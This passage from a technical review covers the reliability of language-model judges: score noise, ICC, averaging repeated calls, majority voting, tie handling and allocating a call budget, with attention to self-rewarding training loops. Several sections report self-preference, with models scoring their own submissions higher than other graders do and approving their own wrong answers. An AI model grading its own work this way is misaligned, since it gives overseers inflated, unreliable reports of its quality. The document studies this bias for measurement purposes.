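The ICC of a single score was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. For both judges together, differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and judge noise within questions accounted for the other 44.7%. The noise had a variance of 0.359, or a standard deviation of about 0.60 points.

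Yagubyan describes the variance between questions as genuine differences in quality, but the data cannot show that. A judge that is lenient about role-play and strict about code would also produce stable differences between questions, and those differences would be systematic error.

For training, most of this variance is irrelevant anyway. DPO and GRPO both compare a response only with others to the same prompt, so it makes no difference if a judge scores every answer to one question two points higher than every answer to another. The relevant reliability is therefore

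variance between answers to one question / (variance between answers to one question + variance of the judge noise).

A judge's reliability in ranking answers to the same question can be far lower than its ordinary ICC. For example, if the variance is 0.40 between questions, 0.04 between answers to the same question, and 0.36 from judge noise, the ordinary ICC is (0.40 + 0.04)/0.80 = 0.55, close to GPT-4o-mini's. The reliability for ranking answers to one question is only 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36) = 0.10.

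The 0.04 is an assumption, but Yagubyan's results suggest that it is realistic for close answers. The average gap between the mean scores of the two answers to a question was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.60, scoring each answer once ranks the two correctly about 59% of the time when the gap is 0.19 and about 66% when it is 0.36, compared with 50% by chance.

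Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, and both sets averaged above 9 out of 10. On a hard mathematics problem, a model may produce both correct and wrong answers, and a competent judge's scores would differ much more. The reliability that matters for a reward therefore changes from prompt to prompt, and a single coefficient for a whole benchmark doesn't show this variation.

### Do these figures apply to self-scores?

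Very few studies have asked a model to judge its own answer more than once. In one of them, by Yagubyan, GPT-4o-mini had an ICC of 0.608 on its own answers and 0.533 on GPT-4o's. GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote neither set, had ICCs of 0.772 and 0.781.

This is weak evidence that self-scores are more reliable. With 29 questions, each of GPT-4o-mini's coefficients has a standard error of roughly 0.065, so chance could easily explain the difference between them. A higher ICC may also reflect larger score differences among the judge's own answers rather than less noise in its scores.

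In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, wrote data science projects and graded them against a 26-item rubric. When the same grader scored the same final submission three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. This average covers all 147 runs, and because every writer was paired with every grader, including itself, models graded their own work in only 21 of them. The average therefore mostly describes the grading of other models' work. Models also scored their own final submissions about 9 points higher than the other graders did, which is more than twice the typical difference between repeated scores.

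Other work on self-evaluation measures related quantities:

- *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models grade their own and one another's conversations. All eleven favored themselves, by 2.6 points on average, which is a shift in the expected score rather than a measure of noise.
- *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held the model's answer fixed but reworded the request for a confidence rating. Equivalent wordings changed the rating enough to affect decisions based on a threshold.
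- *CREAM* (2024) checked whether a self-rewarding model ranked responses in the same order from one training round to the next, so the judge itself had changed.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty avoided self-scoring on purpose, because they considered it circular.

There is little direct evidence on self-scores, but of the results for other models' answers, the standard deviation across calls is the most likely to carry over. Sampling and rounding work the same way whoever wrote the text, so a judge's scores should be about as noisy on its own answers if the prompt, temperature and type of answer are the same. The exception is probably near the top of the scale. If self-preference pushes most scores close to the maximum, they have less room to vary, so exact agreement rises without the scores becoming more informative.

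Alpha and the ICC are much less likely to carry over, because a model's answers to one prompt usually differ less than the responses in a benchmark. Zhao and Li's figures for the GPT model imply a noise standard deviation of about 0.21 points and a spread of about 0.8 points between students' answers. If the spread were only 0.2 points, the same noise would reduce the ICC from 0.935 to about 0.47. Results at temperature 0 carry over least to a loop like Yuan and colleagues', which samples its judgements at a temperature of 0.7.

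Such a loop produces the data for a direct measurement, because it scores each of four candidate answers to a prompt three times. The variation among the three scores of one answer gives the noise variance. The variance of the four mean scores, minus a third of the noise variance, gives the variance between answers to that prompt. Averaging both variances over thousands of prompts would give a precise estimate of the reliability of single self-scores, without extra judge calls.

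## What averaging does to random error

The variance of a judge's single scores determines how much noise remains when several are averaged. This calculation depends only on how the calls to the judge are sampled, so it applies to self-scores as well as to scores of other models' answers. None of the relevant experiments was designed to have a model grade its own answers, so their results concern judging in general.

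### Why the variance falls as 1/k

Suppose a judge scores one response k times with the same prompt and settings. Let v be the variance of the judge noise. The argument has two premises.

The calls must be independent, meaning that a result above the expected score on one call doesn't make such a result more likely on the next. Two scores for a good answer will usually both be high because they share an expected score, but independence only requires their deviations from it to be unrelated.

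The noise must also average to zero. It does so by definition if no calls are excluded, because the expected score is the mean over infinitely many calls.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of the k scores has a variance of kv. Dividing the sum by k to get the mean divides its variance by k²:

variance of the mean = kv/k² = v/k.

If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the mean of three has a standard deviation of 0.46, the mean of eight 0.28 and the mean of eleven 0.24. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many calls. The first two extra calls remove two thirds of the original noise variance, and the next eight remove only another quarter of it.

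Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, use the same reasoning to explain why they average eight scores. Their judge models rated four candidate responses per question from 1 to 10, at temperature 1. The eight scores for a response had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on average, so the standard error of their mean was roughly 0.11 points. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, averaging eight scores instead of using one reduced ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%.

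### Where the premises fail

A cache stores a reply and returns it when the same request arrives again. If nine calls return only three distinct replies, three times each, the variance of the mean is v/3, not v/9. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, deliberately created this situation with answers to 128 mathematics problems. The first two calls always agreed, so the model looked perfectly consistent, but the accuracy of votes over more calls differed from the prediction by up to 0.78 percentage points.

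Calls can also be partly dependent. If the deviations of any two calls have a correlation of r, then

variance of the mean = v · [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

With r = 0.2, eight calls are worth only 3.3 independent ones, and no number of calls is worth more than five.

Requesting several replies at once does not in itself create such a correlation. Lail and Markham obtained their eight scores from one request, so they paid for the prompt only once, but the model still sampled each reply separately. The lack of correlation is less certain at temperature 0, where scores differ only through rounding. Replies that a server processes in the same batch may share rounding errors, so eight simultaneous calls might vary less than eight spread over a day. Averaging still improved accuracy in Lail and Markham's test at that temperature, so the replies were not all identical.

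Asking for several scores within one reply is much worse. The model has the first score in its context when it generates the second, so it tends to repeat that score. A mistake in the shared reasoning also affects every score.

Putting several criteria into one call also saves money, but it can shift the expected verdicts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well six judges could tell whether a research report or a record of a coding agent's work met given criteria. On the coding records, which averaged 49,400 tokens, every judge became less accurate when a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. On the much shorter research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions.

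Discarding replies without a readable score can shift the mean of the remaining scores away from the judge's expected score. Suppose a judge gives a response a 2 or a 4 with equal probability, so the expected score is 3. The justifications for a 2 are longer because they list faults, and half of them hit the length limit before the score appears. Two thirds of the remaining scores are then 4s, and the average approaches 3.33 instead of 3 as the number of calls grows. Retrying failed calls has the same effect, because the replacement scores also come only from readable replies, where 4s are overrepresented.

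Lail and Markham retried unreadable replies up to three times. Liu's tests counted them as a "No", which keeps every call but biases the verdict towards "No". Either rule is harmless when unreadable replies are rare, and Liu's two main tests had none.

Some systems also vary the wording of the judging prompt. If the system randomly picks a wording from a fixed list for each call, the calls remain independent, and their mean approaches the average over all the wordings. If it picks one wording and uses it for all k calls, making more calls cannot average out the effect of that choice.

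### The reliability of an averaged score

Averaging reduces the noise but leaves the differences between responses as they are. Let b be the variance of the expected scores across responses. The reliability of a single score is R = b/(b + v), and for the mean of k scores v/k takes the place of v:

R_k = b / (b + v/k) = kb / (kb + v).

Dividing the top and bottom by b + v turns kb into kR and v into 1 − R, which gives

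R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it independently in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a psychological test becomes when it is made longer.

The table applies it to three single-call reliabilities. Yagubyan measured the upper two, for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, across answers to different questions. The third is the earlier hypothetical figure for ranking close answers to the same question.

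| Single call | k = 3 | k = 8 | k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.774 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.575 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

For GPT-4o-mini, three calls reach 0.80, which many researchers would accept. Reaching 0.80 for close answers to one question takes 36 calls. A self-rewarding loop compares answers to one question, so the bottom row may fit it better when the candidates are similar.

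R_k measures how closely the mean scores follow the judge's own expected scores, not how closely they follow real quality. Its square root is the correlation between the mean and expected scores. If the expected scores correlate with real quality at 0.6 and R = 0.575, single scores correlate with quality at 0.6 × √0.575 ≈ 0.45 and means of eight scores at 0.57. Averaging more scores would bring the correlation closer to 0.6 but not above it.

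### Ranking two responses

Preference pairs depend on order, so the more direct question is how often noise puts two responses the wrong way round. Suppose a judge's expected scores for two responses are 3.8 and 3.3, and single scores for each have a standard deviation of 0.8. With k calls per response, the difference between the two means has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.64/k + 0.64/k = 1.28/k. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the probability that it falls below zero is

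P(wrong order) = Φ(−0.5 / √(1.28/k)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

| Calls per response | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.40 | 11% |
| 11 | 0.34 | 7% |

Yuan and colleagues' loop uses three calls, and its successor, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, uses eleven. The normal approximation treats scores as continuous, so it leaves out ties, which are common when k is small and scores are whole numbers.

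The number of calls needed to reach a given error rate grows with the inverse square of the gap between the expected scores. If the gap is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the order is wrong 46% of the time with one call per response and still 38% of the time with eleven. Reducing that to 7% would take 275 calls per response.

"Wrong" here means contrary to the judge's own expected scores. If the response with the expected score of 3.3 is actually the better one, the same table gives the chance of choosing correctly, and averaging eleven calls reduces that chance from 33% to 7%.

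### Mean, median and majority

The v/k result is about the mean. Some systems take the median or the most frequent score instead, and these rules can pick different winners from the same calls. Suppose a judge scores two answers five times each:

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer B | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 3 | 3 |

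B has the higher mean, but A wins under the other two rules. The better choice depends on why A scored so low in two calls. If the judge found a real error in those calls that it missed in the other three, the mean reflects that error but the median does not. If the judge misread the answer in those two calls, the median is better because it discounts the low scores.

Making more calls does not make the rules agree, because each approaches a different property of the judge's score distribution. The two answers with expected scores of 4.1 and 3.7 in the earlier example both have a median and a most likely score of 4, so taking the median or the most common score over many calls almost always produces a tie. The median is also noisier than the mean when the noise is roughly normal, with about 35% higher variance for three calls.

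Wang and colleagues compared the rules using the judges' score probabilities, which removes sampling noise. The mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt format and test set. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9 without an explanation. A tie counts as half right.

| Rule | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
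|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. When the other rules did not tie a pair, they were about as accurate as the mean. A finer scale therefore helped the median and the rounded mean. On a scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's rounded mean reached 86.5% accuracy, close to the unrounded mean's 86.7%. The accuracy of the most likely score fell to 81.7% because its tie rate stayed at about a fifth.

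Rounding early also loses information when a judge compares two answers. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare each pair in both orders, with ties allowed. Accuracy was 56.7% when they chose a verdict for each order and then combined the verdicts, but 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before choosing a verdict. When the two orders give opposite verdicts, the verdicts cancel out, but the probabilities still show which preference was stronger.

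*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) seems to favor voting over averaging, but only when a majority must agree. It combined scores from reworded versions of a prompt, rather than from repeated calls with one wording, and measured how well the combined scores correlated with human scores on three datasets. Accepting a score only if more than half of the calls agreed gave the highest correlations, 0.55 to 0.63. The mean gave 0.54 to 0.55, and the most frequent score gave the lowest, 0.44 to 0.47.

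But that rule gives no score without such agreement, so its correlation covers only the less contested items. When the researchers used the mean for the remaining items, the correlation across all items was 0.61 on one dataset, compared with 0.54 for the mean alone, and slightly below the mean's on the other two. The study is therefore better evidence for leaving out contested items than for voting. Leaving items out is workable in a training loop, which can generate more candidates, but not in a benchmark that must score every answer.

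The median is easier to justify when the scores come from different judges. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, takes the median of three judge models' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot skew the result. If the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a value that no judge gave. When the same verdicts come from repeated calls to one judge, there is no outlying judge to guard against, and the mean estimates how often that judge approves the response, which helps distinguish a borderline response from a clear one.

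### Expected scores from token probabilities

When a judge prints only a score, a single call can provide the whole distribution if the system reads the probabilities of the score tokens. An early system, G-Eval, used this in 2023. For possible scores s₁ to sₙ with probabilities p(s₁) to p(sₙ), it calculates

score = p(s₁)·s₁ + p(s₂)·s₂ + … + p(sₙ)·sₙ,

which is the judge's expected score at a temperature of 1. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave two reasons for the weighting. One number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated the scores, and models kept to whole numbers even when asked for decimals, so there were many ties.

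GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 scores at temperature 1 and used their frequencies as estimates, which amounts to averaging with k = 20. On the SummEval summaries, weighting scores by probability raised the average Spearman rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514, for GPT-4. But it lowered GPT-4's Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, from 0.446 to 0.418. The researchers attribute this to how ties inflate tau.

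If the judge writes a justification before its score, token probabilities cannot replace repeated calls, because they miss the variation between justifications. A system can combine the two methods by sampling k justifications and averaging the probability-weighted score after each. If v_n is the variance of the score after a fixed justification and v_j is the variance between justifications, the result has variance v_j/k, compared with (v_n + v_j)/k for ordinary averaging. The difference is small when the justification nearly determines the score, as it did for GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' tests.

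Wang and colleagues also found that a judge could do better without giving an explanation. With the mean, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one, while GPT-4o's was 88.0% and 87.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations because it leaves out the mean over many explained runs, which a self-rewarding loop uses.

Turning sampling off is the cheapest way to get a stable score, but it does not give the expected score, because the judge's one justification need not be typical. In the summary-checking test by Haldar and Hockenmaier, runs without sampling matched human labels slightly less often than the average sampled run did, and less often than the majority of three:

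| Judge | No sampling | One sampled run | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4% | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.3% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

These figures are balanced accuracies, which give consistent and inconsistent summaries equal weight. The differences between the first two columns are too small to support a strong conclusion.

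### When a majority vote converges on the wrong verdict

For a yes-or-no verdict, the median and the majority are the same, and so is the mean if it is rounded to the nearer verdict. What matters then is q, the probability that a single call gives the right verdict on the item in question. A vote of three is right if all three calls are right, which has a probability of q³, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3q²(1 − q). Its accuracy is therefore

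q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³.

Subtracting q gives the change compared with a single call:

3q² − 2q³ − q = q(1 − q)(2q − 1).

The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below. The same threshold holds for any larger odd number of votes. As k grows, the share of correct calls approaches q, so the majority is almost always right if q is above one half and almost always wrong if it is below.

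| Votes | Accuracy if q = 0.6 | Accuracy if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Liu proves that a vote over an even number of calls, with ties broken at random, is exactly as accurate as a vote with one call fewer, so adding a fourth call to three does not improve accuracy.

With more than two possible verdicts, the right one can win with fewer than half of the calls if the wrong ones split the rest. As the number of calls grows, the vote converges on the judge's most probable verdict. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Cordero-Encinar and Duncan have calculated how reliably a given number of calls identifies that verdict, and they propose a rule for when to stop sampling. Even when the most probable verdict is identified with certainty, it may be wrong.

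Majority voting makes a judge more accurate on an item only if each vote has a better than 50% chance of being right on that item, so the judge's average accuracy does not show whether voting will help. A judge with a 70% chance of being right on every item reaches 78% accuracy with a majority of three independent votes. A judge that is always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the rest has the same average accuracy, but voting leaves it at 70%.

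In a mixture of easy and hard items, accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose q, the chance that a single vote is correct, is 0.85 on half of the items and 0.4 on the other half. Average accuracy is 62.5% with one vote, 64.6% with three, 62.2% with eleven and 51% with 101. Accuracy on the easy items levels off near 100% after a few votes, while accuracy on the hard items keeps falling. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) proves that this pattern occurs when a set is easy on the whole but contains a large enough share of hard questions.

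Liu shows that two calls per item, on a set with known answers, can be enough to tell whether a majority vote over three calls will be more accurate than a single call. The vote must help if items with exactly one correct call are more than twice as common as items with none. In one test, Llama 3.1-8B decided whether two questions had the same meaning, at a temperature of 2. Of 6,144 items, 2,310 had one correct call and 966 had none, which meets the condition. On the 1,024 items that received a third call, the majority vote was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a single call.

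A large gain from voting does not mean the judge is good. On a different sample of the same task, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 increased the gain from five votes from about zero to 2.6 points. But it also lowered the accuracy of a single call from 65.3% to 60.2%, so five votes at the high temperature were less accurate than one vote at the low temperature.

These tests used questions with fixed labels. A model that judges its own answers may fall below the threshold more often, because the false belief that caused a mistake can also lead it to approve the mistake. Suppose it approves a wrong answer in 70% of calls. A single call then catches the mistake 30% of the time, and a majority vote over eleven calls catches it only 8% of the time. If the system instead uses the share of approvals as the score, the wrong answer scores about 0.7, still below a correct answer that the model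 approves in 95% of calls.

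## How much accuracy repeated judging buys, and at what cost

Extra calls reduce judge noise at a predictable rate, but they improve accuracy only where noise determined the outcome. Measured gains range from less than 1 to 19 percentage points. None of the experiments separately examines a model's scores for its own answers, so the results concern judging in general. The formulas for dividing a budget require only variances and prices, so they also apply to self-scores.

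### Eight calls instead of one

The most detailed measurement, from April 2026, is by Lail and Markham of Composo AI. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges that covers factuality, relevance, mathematics, precise instructions and safety. Each question has four answers, one of which is labelled the best. The judge explained and scored each answer separately, with built-in reasoning switched off. A judgment counted as correct only if the best answer had a higher mean score than each of the other three, so a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

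| Judge | 1 call per answer | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Eight calls raised accuracy by 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for the mini model and 19.1 for the nano model. Three calls gave about 70% of each gain. This is close to what we would expect from the variance formula, since three calls remove 76% as much noise variance as eight.

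Eight calls to GPT-5.4 cost five times as much as one, because they share a single charge for the prompt. At the same prices, three calls should cost about 2.1 times as much as one. Going from one call to three should therefore add 6.7 points of accuracy for a little more than the price of one call, while going from three to eight adds 3.1 points for almost three times that price. Smaller models are much cheaper, and eight calls to the nano model nearly matched the accuracy of one call to GPT-5.4 at 0.4 times the price.

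Anthropic's models gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 82.7% with eight calls. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 beat both larger models, reaching 84.8% with eight calls at 1.3 times the price of a single GPT-5.4 call. The paper's headline gain of 13.5 points mixes the effect of averaging with changes of model and prompt, because it compares eight calls to Haiku, using an improved prompt, with one call to Sonnet.

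Accuracy stayed low in some subjects. On questions with precise formatting instructions, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 34.0% to only 44.7%, while on safety questions it rose from 87.3% to 92.1%.

Lowering the temperature was not a substitute for averaging. A single call to GPT-5.4 was between 71% and 73% accurate at every temperature tested. Averaging eight calls at temperature 0 raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, because a hosted model's outputs vary even at that setting, but averaging eight calls at temperature 1 reached 81.5%. Accuracy was probably lower at temperature 0 because the calls produce only a few of the justifications the judge could write, so their mean score stays further from the average over all possible justifications.

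These results come from a single round of data collection on one benchmark of short texts. Lail and Markham also point out that reasoning before scoring may itself reduce noise, which would make some of the repeated calls unnecessary. Averaging may therefore improve accuracy less on newer models that always reason.

### How much of the gain is tie-breaking

Averaging eight scores made ties much rarer for GPT-5.4. If the published tie rates count ties for the top score, subtraction gives the share of questions on which a wrong answer alone had the highest score. The table also includes a version of the prompt with one added sentence naming what matters most for the type of question, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer in mathematics.

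| Setup | Best answer alone on top | Tie | Wrong answer alone on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Eight calls | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| One call, added sentence | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Eight calls, added sentence | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Averaging eight calls instead of using one cut the share of questions that ended in a tie by 15.9 percentage points. On net, the share with a correct choice rose by 9.8 points and the share with a clear mistake rose by 6.1. Among questions with a single winner, accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, because averaging also picks a winner on hard questions that a single call leaves tied.

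A coin toss would have resolved some of those ties correctly without any extra model calls. If every tie is between the best answer and one other, random tie-breaking raises the single-call result to 81.9% and the eight-call result to 83.8%, a gain of about 2 points. If every tie involves all four answers, the results are 76.8% and 82.6%, a gain of 5.8 points. Ties that exclude the best answer would make the gain larger, since a coin toss cannot select it. So probably about 4 to 8 of the 9.8 points come from counting ties as mistakes, and the rest from better judgement than chance.

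By analogy with these figures, averaging would give a training loop that discards ties usable comparisons from more prompts, but the share of those comparisons that are wrong would rise from about 10% to 15%. By contrast, the added sentence turned 3 percentage points of ties into correct choices with one call, without adding any clear mistakes, and raised the cost by about a tenth. The judge noise barely changed, with an average standard deviation of 0.31 points against 0.32, so the sentence must have worked by moving the expected scores apart.

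The treatment of ties can even reverse a conclusion. In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B voted four times on each pair of answers, twice in each order. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of even splits from 19.06% to 38.75%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when splits counted as failures, but rose by 8.0 points when splits were settled by coin flip. The difference of 9.84 points is half the increase in splits, because a coin flip is right half the time.

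Feng and colleagues compared a single call with a four-call vote on 120 new items, under eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule. Always using a single call was about 2.5 points more accurate, on average, than always using the vote. The vote varied less, but under the strict rule, split votes lowered accuracy more than the reduced variation raised it.

### Votes that cannot tie, and votes that add little

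Three votes on a yes-or-no question cannot tie, so they show what voting adds when ties are not a factor. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary-checking test, a majority of three beat a single run by 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B and by 2.3 and 2.5 points for the other two judges. For Qwen and the distilled DeepSeek model, the majority also beat the best of the three individual runs, so voting did more than protect against an unlucky run. These gains are close to the lower estimate for GPT-5.4 after random tie-breaking.

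The flip rate limits how much voting can improve accuracy. If a judge is right in 80% of its calls on an item, the flip rate is 20%, and a majority vote over unlimited calls raises accuracy on that item by 20 points. If the judge is right in only 30% of its calls, the flip rate is 30% and the same vote lowers accuracy by 30 points. Over a whole set of two-way questions, voting can therefore add at most the average flip rate, however many calls are made, and it adds that much only if the majority is right on every item where verdicts vary.

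Even 32 calls added little accuracy for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained for repeated sampling (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). On each call, the model writes its own principles for the question, uses them to criticise the answers and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The system then adds up each answer's scores across all calls, which gives the same ranking as averaging them.

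| Method | Overall score on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One call | 69.9 |
| Sum of 8 calls | 70.6 |
| Sum of 32 calls | 71.0 |
| Sum of selected calls out of 32 | 72.8 |

In the last row, a separately trained model rates each set of principles and criticism, and only the better ones count towards the sum. This selection added 1.8 points, more than the 31 extra calls did. However, that model learned from examples with known correct verdicts, so the selection brings in outside information and is not just a better way of averaging.

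The design of the judge may explain why plain repetition gained so little. DeepSeek's training rewarded the judge only when the best answer scored strictly higher than the others, which discourages ties, so repeated calls had fewer to break. The judge also scores all the answers to a question in the same call. If its scoring is unusually harsh on that call, it probably lowers all the scores, and the ranking does not change. Lail and Markham's judges scored each answer in a separate call, so an unusually harsh call affected only one answer.

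Voting and longer reasoning also did little for the strongest judges in a study of AI agents that operate computers. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 human-labelled records, asking whether the agent in each had completed its task. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. A majority vote of the three best judges was about one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge and cost several times as much.

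That vote combined different models rather than repeated calls to one, so it does not measure judge noise. Still, combining different models should correct mistakes at least as well as repeating one model, and here the models mostly failed on the same records. At least one judge gave the correct verdict for 99% of the records, but the votes alone did not show which judge was right.

More reasoning helped the weak judges most. It added 2.8 points for the small Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already reasoning at a high setting. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest effort tested.

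Rerunning a judge at temperature 0.7 changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, but its overall accuracy stayed about the same, as did the totals in Yorke's runs. When Sun and colleagues built their training set, they dropped the records on which their judges disagreed and kept about 85%. A self-training loop could apply the same filter to repeated calls to one judge, but it would still keep any mistake the judge makes every time.

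Calling a cheap judge many times is also a limited substitute for using a better one. In this study, judging all the records once cost about $45 with GPT-5.5 and $2 with Gemini 3 Flash, so about 22 Gemini calls cost as much as one GPT-5.5 call. Gemini's accuracy was only 2.5 points lower on the full set, but 10.3 points lower on a subset of 284 hard records, where it recognised 44% of the failed tasks. Extra calls would help only on records where Gemini usually gives the right verdict.

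### Spending more calls where the scores vary

Most systems make the same number of calls for every response. This wastes calls if some responses always get the same score and others get scores that vary widely. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, study how to divide a fixed number of calls, B, among responses so that the largest error in any response's mean score is as small as possible.

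If response i has a noise variance of vᵢ and gets kᵢ calls, its mean score has a variance of vᵢ/kᵢ. The largest of these is smallest when all of them are equal, because otherwise moving a call from a precise mean to an imprecise one would help. Equality requires calls in proportion to the variance:

kᵢ = B · vᵢ / V, where V is the sum of all the variances.

Every mean then has a variance of V/B. The table shows 40 calls divided among four responses.

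| Noise variance | Equal calls | Standard error | Proportional calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.14 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 1.6 | 10 | 0.40 | 32 | 0.22 |

The largest standard error falls from 0.40 to 0.22, but the other three rise. To minimise the sum of the squared errors instead, the number of calls should be proportional to the standard deviation, which here gives about 5, 5, 8 and 22 calls.

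When the variances are known, the algorithm, called ROBIN, gives each new call to the response whose vᵢ/kᵢ is currently largest. In practice they are unknown, so a second version, ROBIN-HOOD, first gives every response the same number of calls and estimates the variances from those. It then applies the same rule to a deliberately high estimate of each variance, which comes down as calls accumulate. Without this overestimate, a response that happened to get three 4s in a row would look free of noise and might never get another call.

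For ROBIN with N responses, Saha and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no mean score is further from its expected score than

√( 2V · ln(2N/δ) / B ).

For 1,000 responses with an average noise variance of 0.36, 50,000 calls and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.39 points. ROBIN-HOOD has a similar guarantee with larger constants, but its proof requires about 350 opening calls per response in this example, which adds up to seven times the entire budget. The guarantee therefore applies only to budgets much larger than those in the experiments.

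The experiments used 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano rated each answer 30 times on each of four qualities, and each simulated call drew from these stored ratings. ROBIN-HOOD started with about 20 calls per answer. The table shows the largest error for GPT-4.1 nano's ratings.

| Quality rated | Equal calls, 50,000 | ROBIN-HOOD, 50,000 | Equal calls, 100,000 |
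|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.413 | 0.265 | 0.291 |
| Correctness | 0.451 | 0.300 | 0.321 |
| Complexity | 0.437 | 0.368 | 0.320 |
| Verbosity | 0.455 | 0.342 | 0.322 |

Across both judges and all four qualities, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error after 50,000 calls was 16% to 36% lower than that of equal allocation. Saha and colleagues conclude that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many calls to reach the same error. That holds in four of the eight comparisons. In the other four, ROBIN-HOOD with half the calls did slightly worse than equal allocation with all of them. The advantage also depended on a setting that they had tuned on these experiments. With a poor choice of that setting, the advantage had disappeared by 50,000 calls.

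An average of 50 calls per answer is far more than a self-rewarding loop makes. Existing systems use three or eleven calls, fewer than the opening phase alone, and variance estimates from so few calls are very noisy.

The goal is also different, because the two answers in a preference pair must be in the right order. Another judging call is therefore most useful when two answers have close mean scores. An answer that scores far below the others needs no further calls, even if its scores are noisy. Saha and colleagues list this kind of targeting as future work.

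Lail and Markham tried something similar on a small budget, with disappointing results. The spread of an answer's eight scores was only a weak sign of error, since in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect judgement, the incorrect one had the larger spread 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. They then used the spread of GPT-5.4 mini's scores to decide how many calls each answer should get from GPT-5.4. With an average of at most two GPT-5.4 calls per answer, accuracy was 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Using two calls for every answer, which should cost about the same, gave 77.3%. The adaptive result comes from only about 340 questions, so the difference could be chance, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

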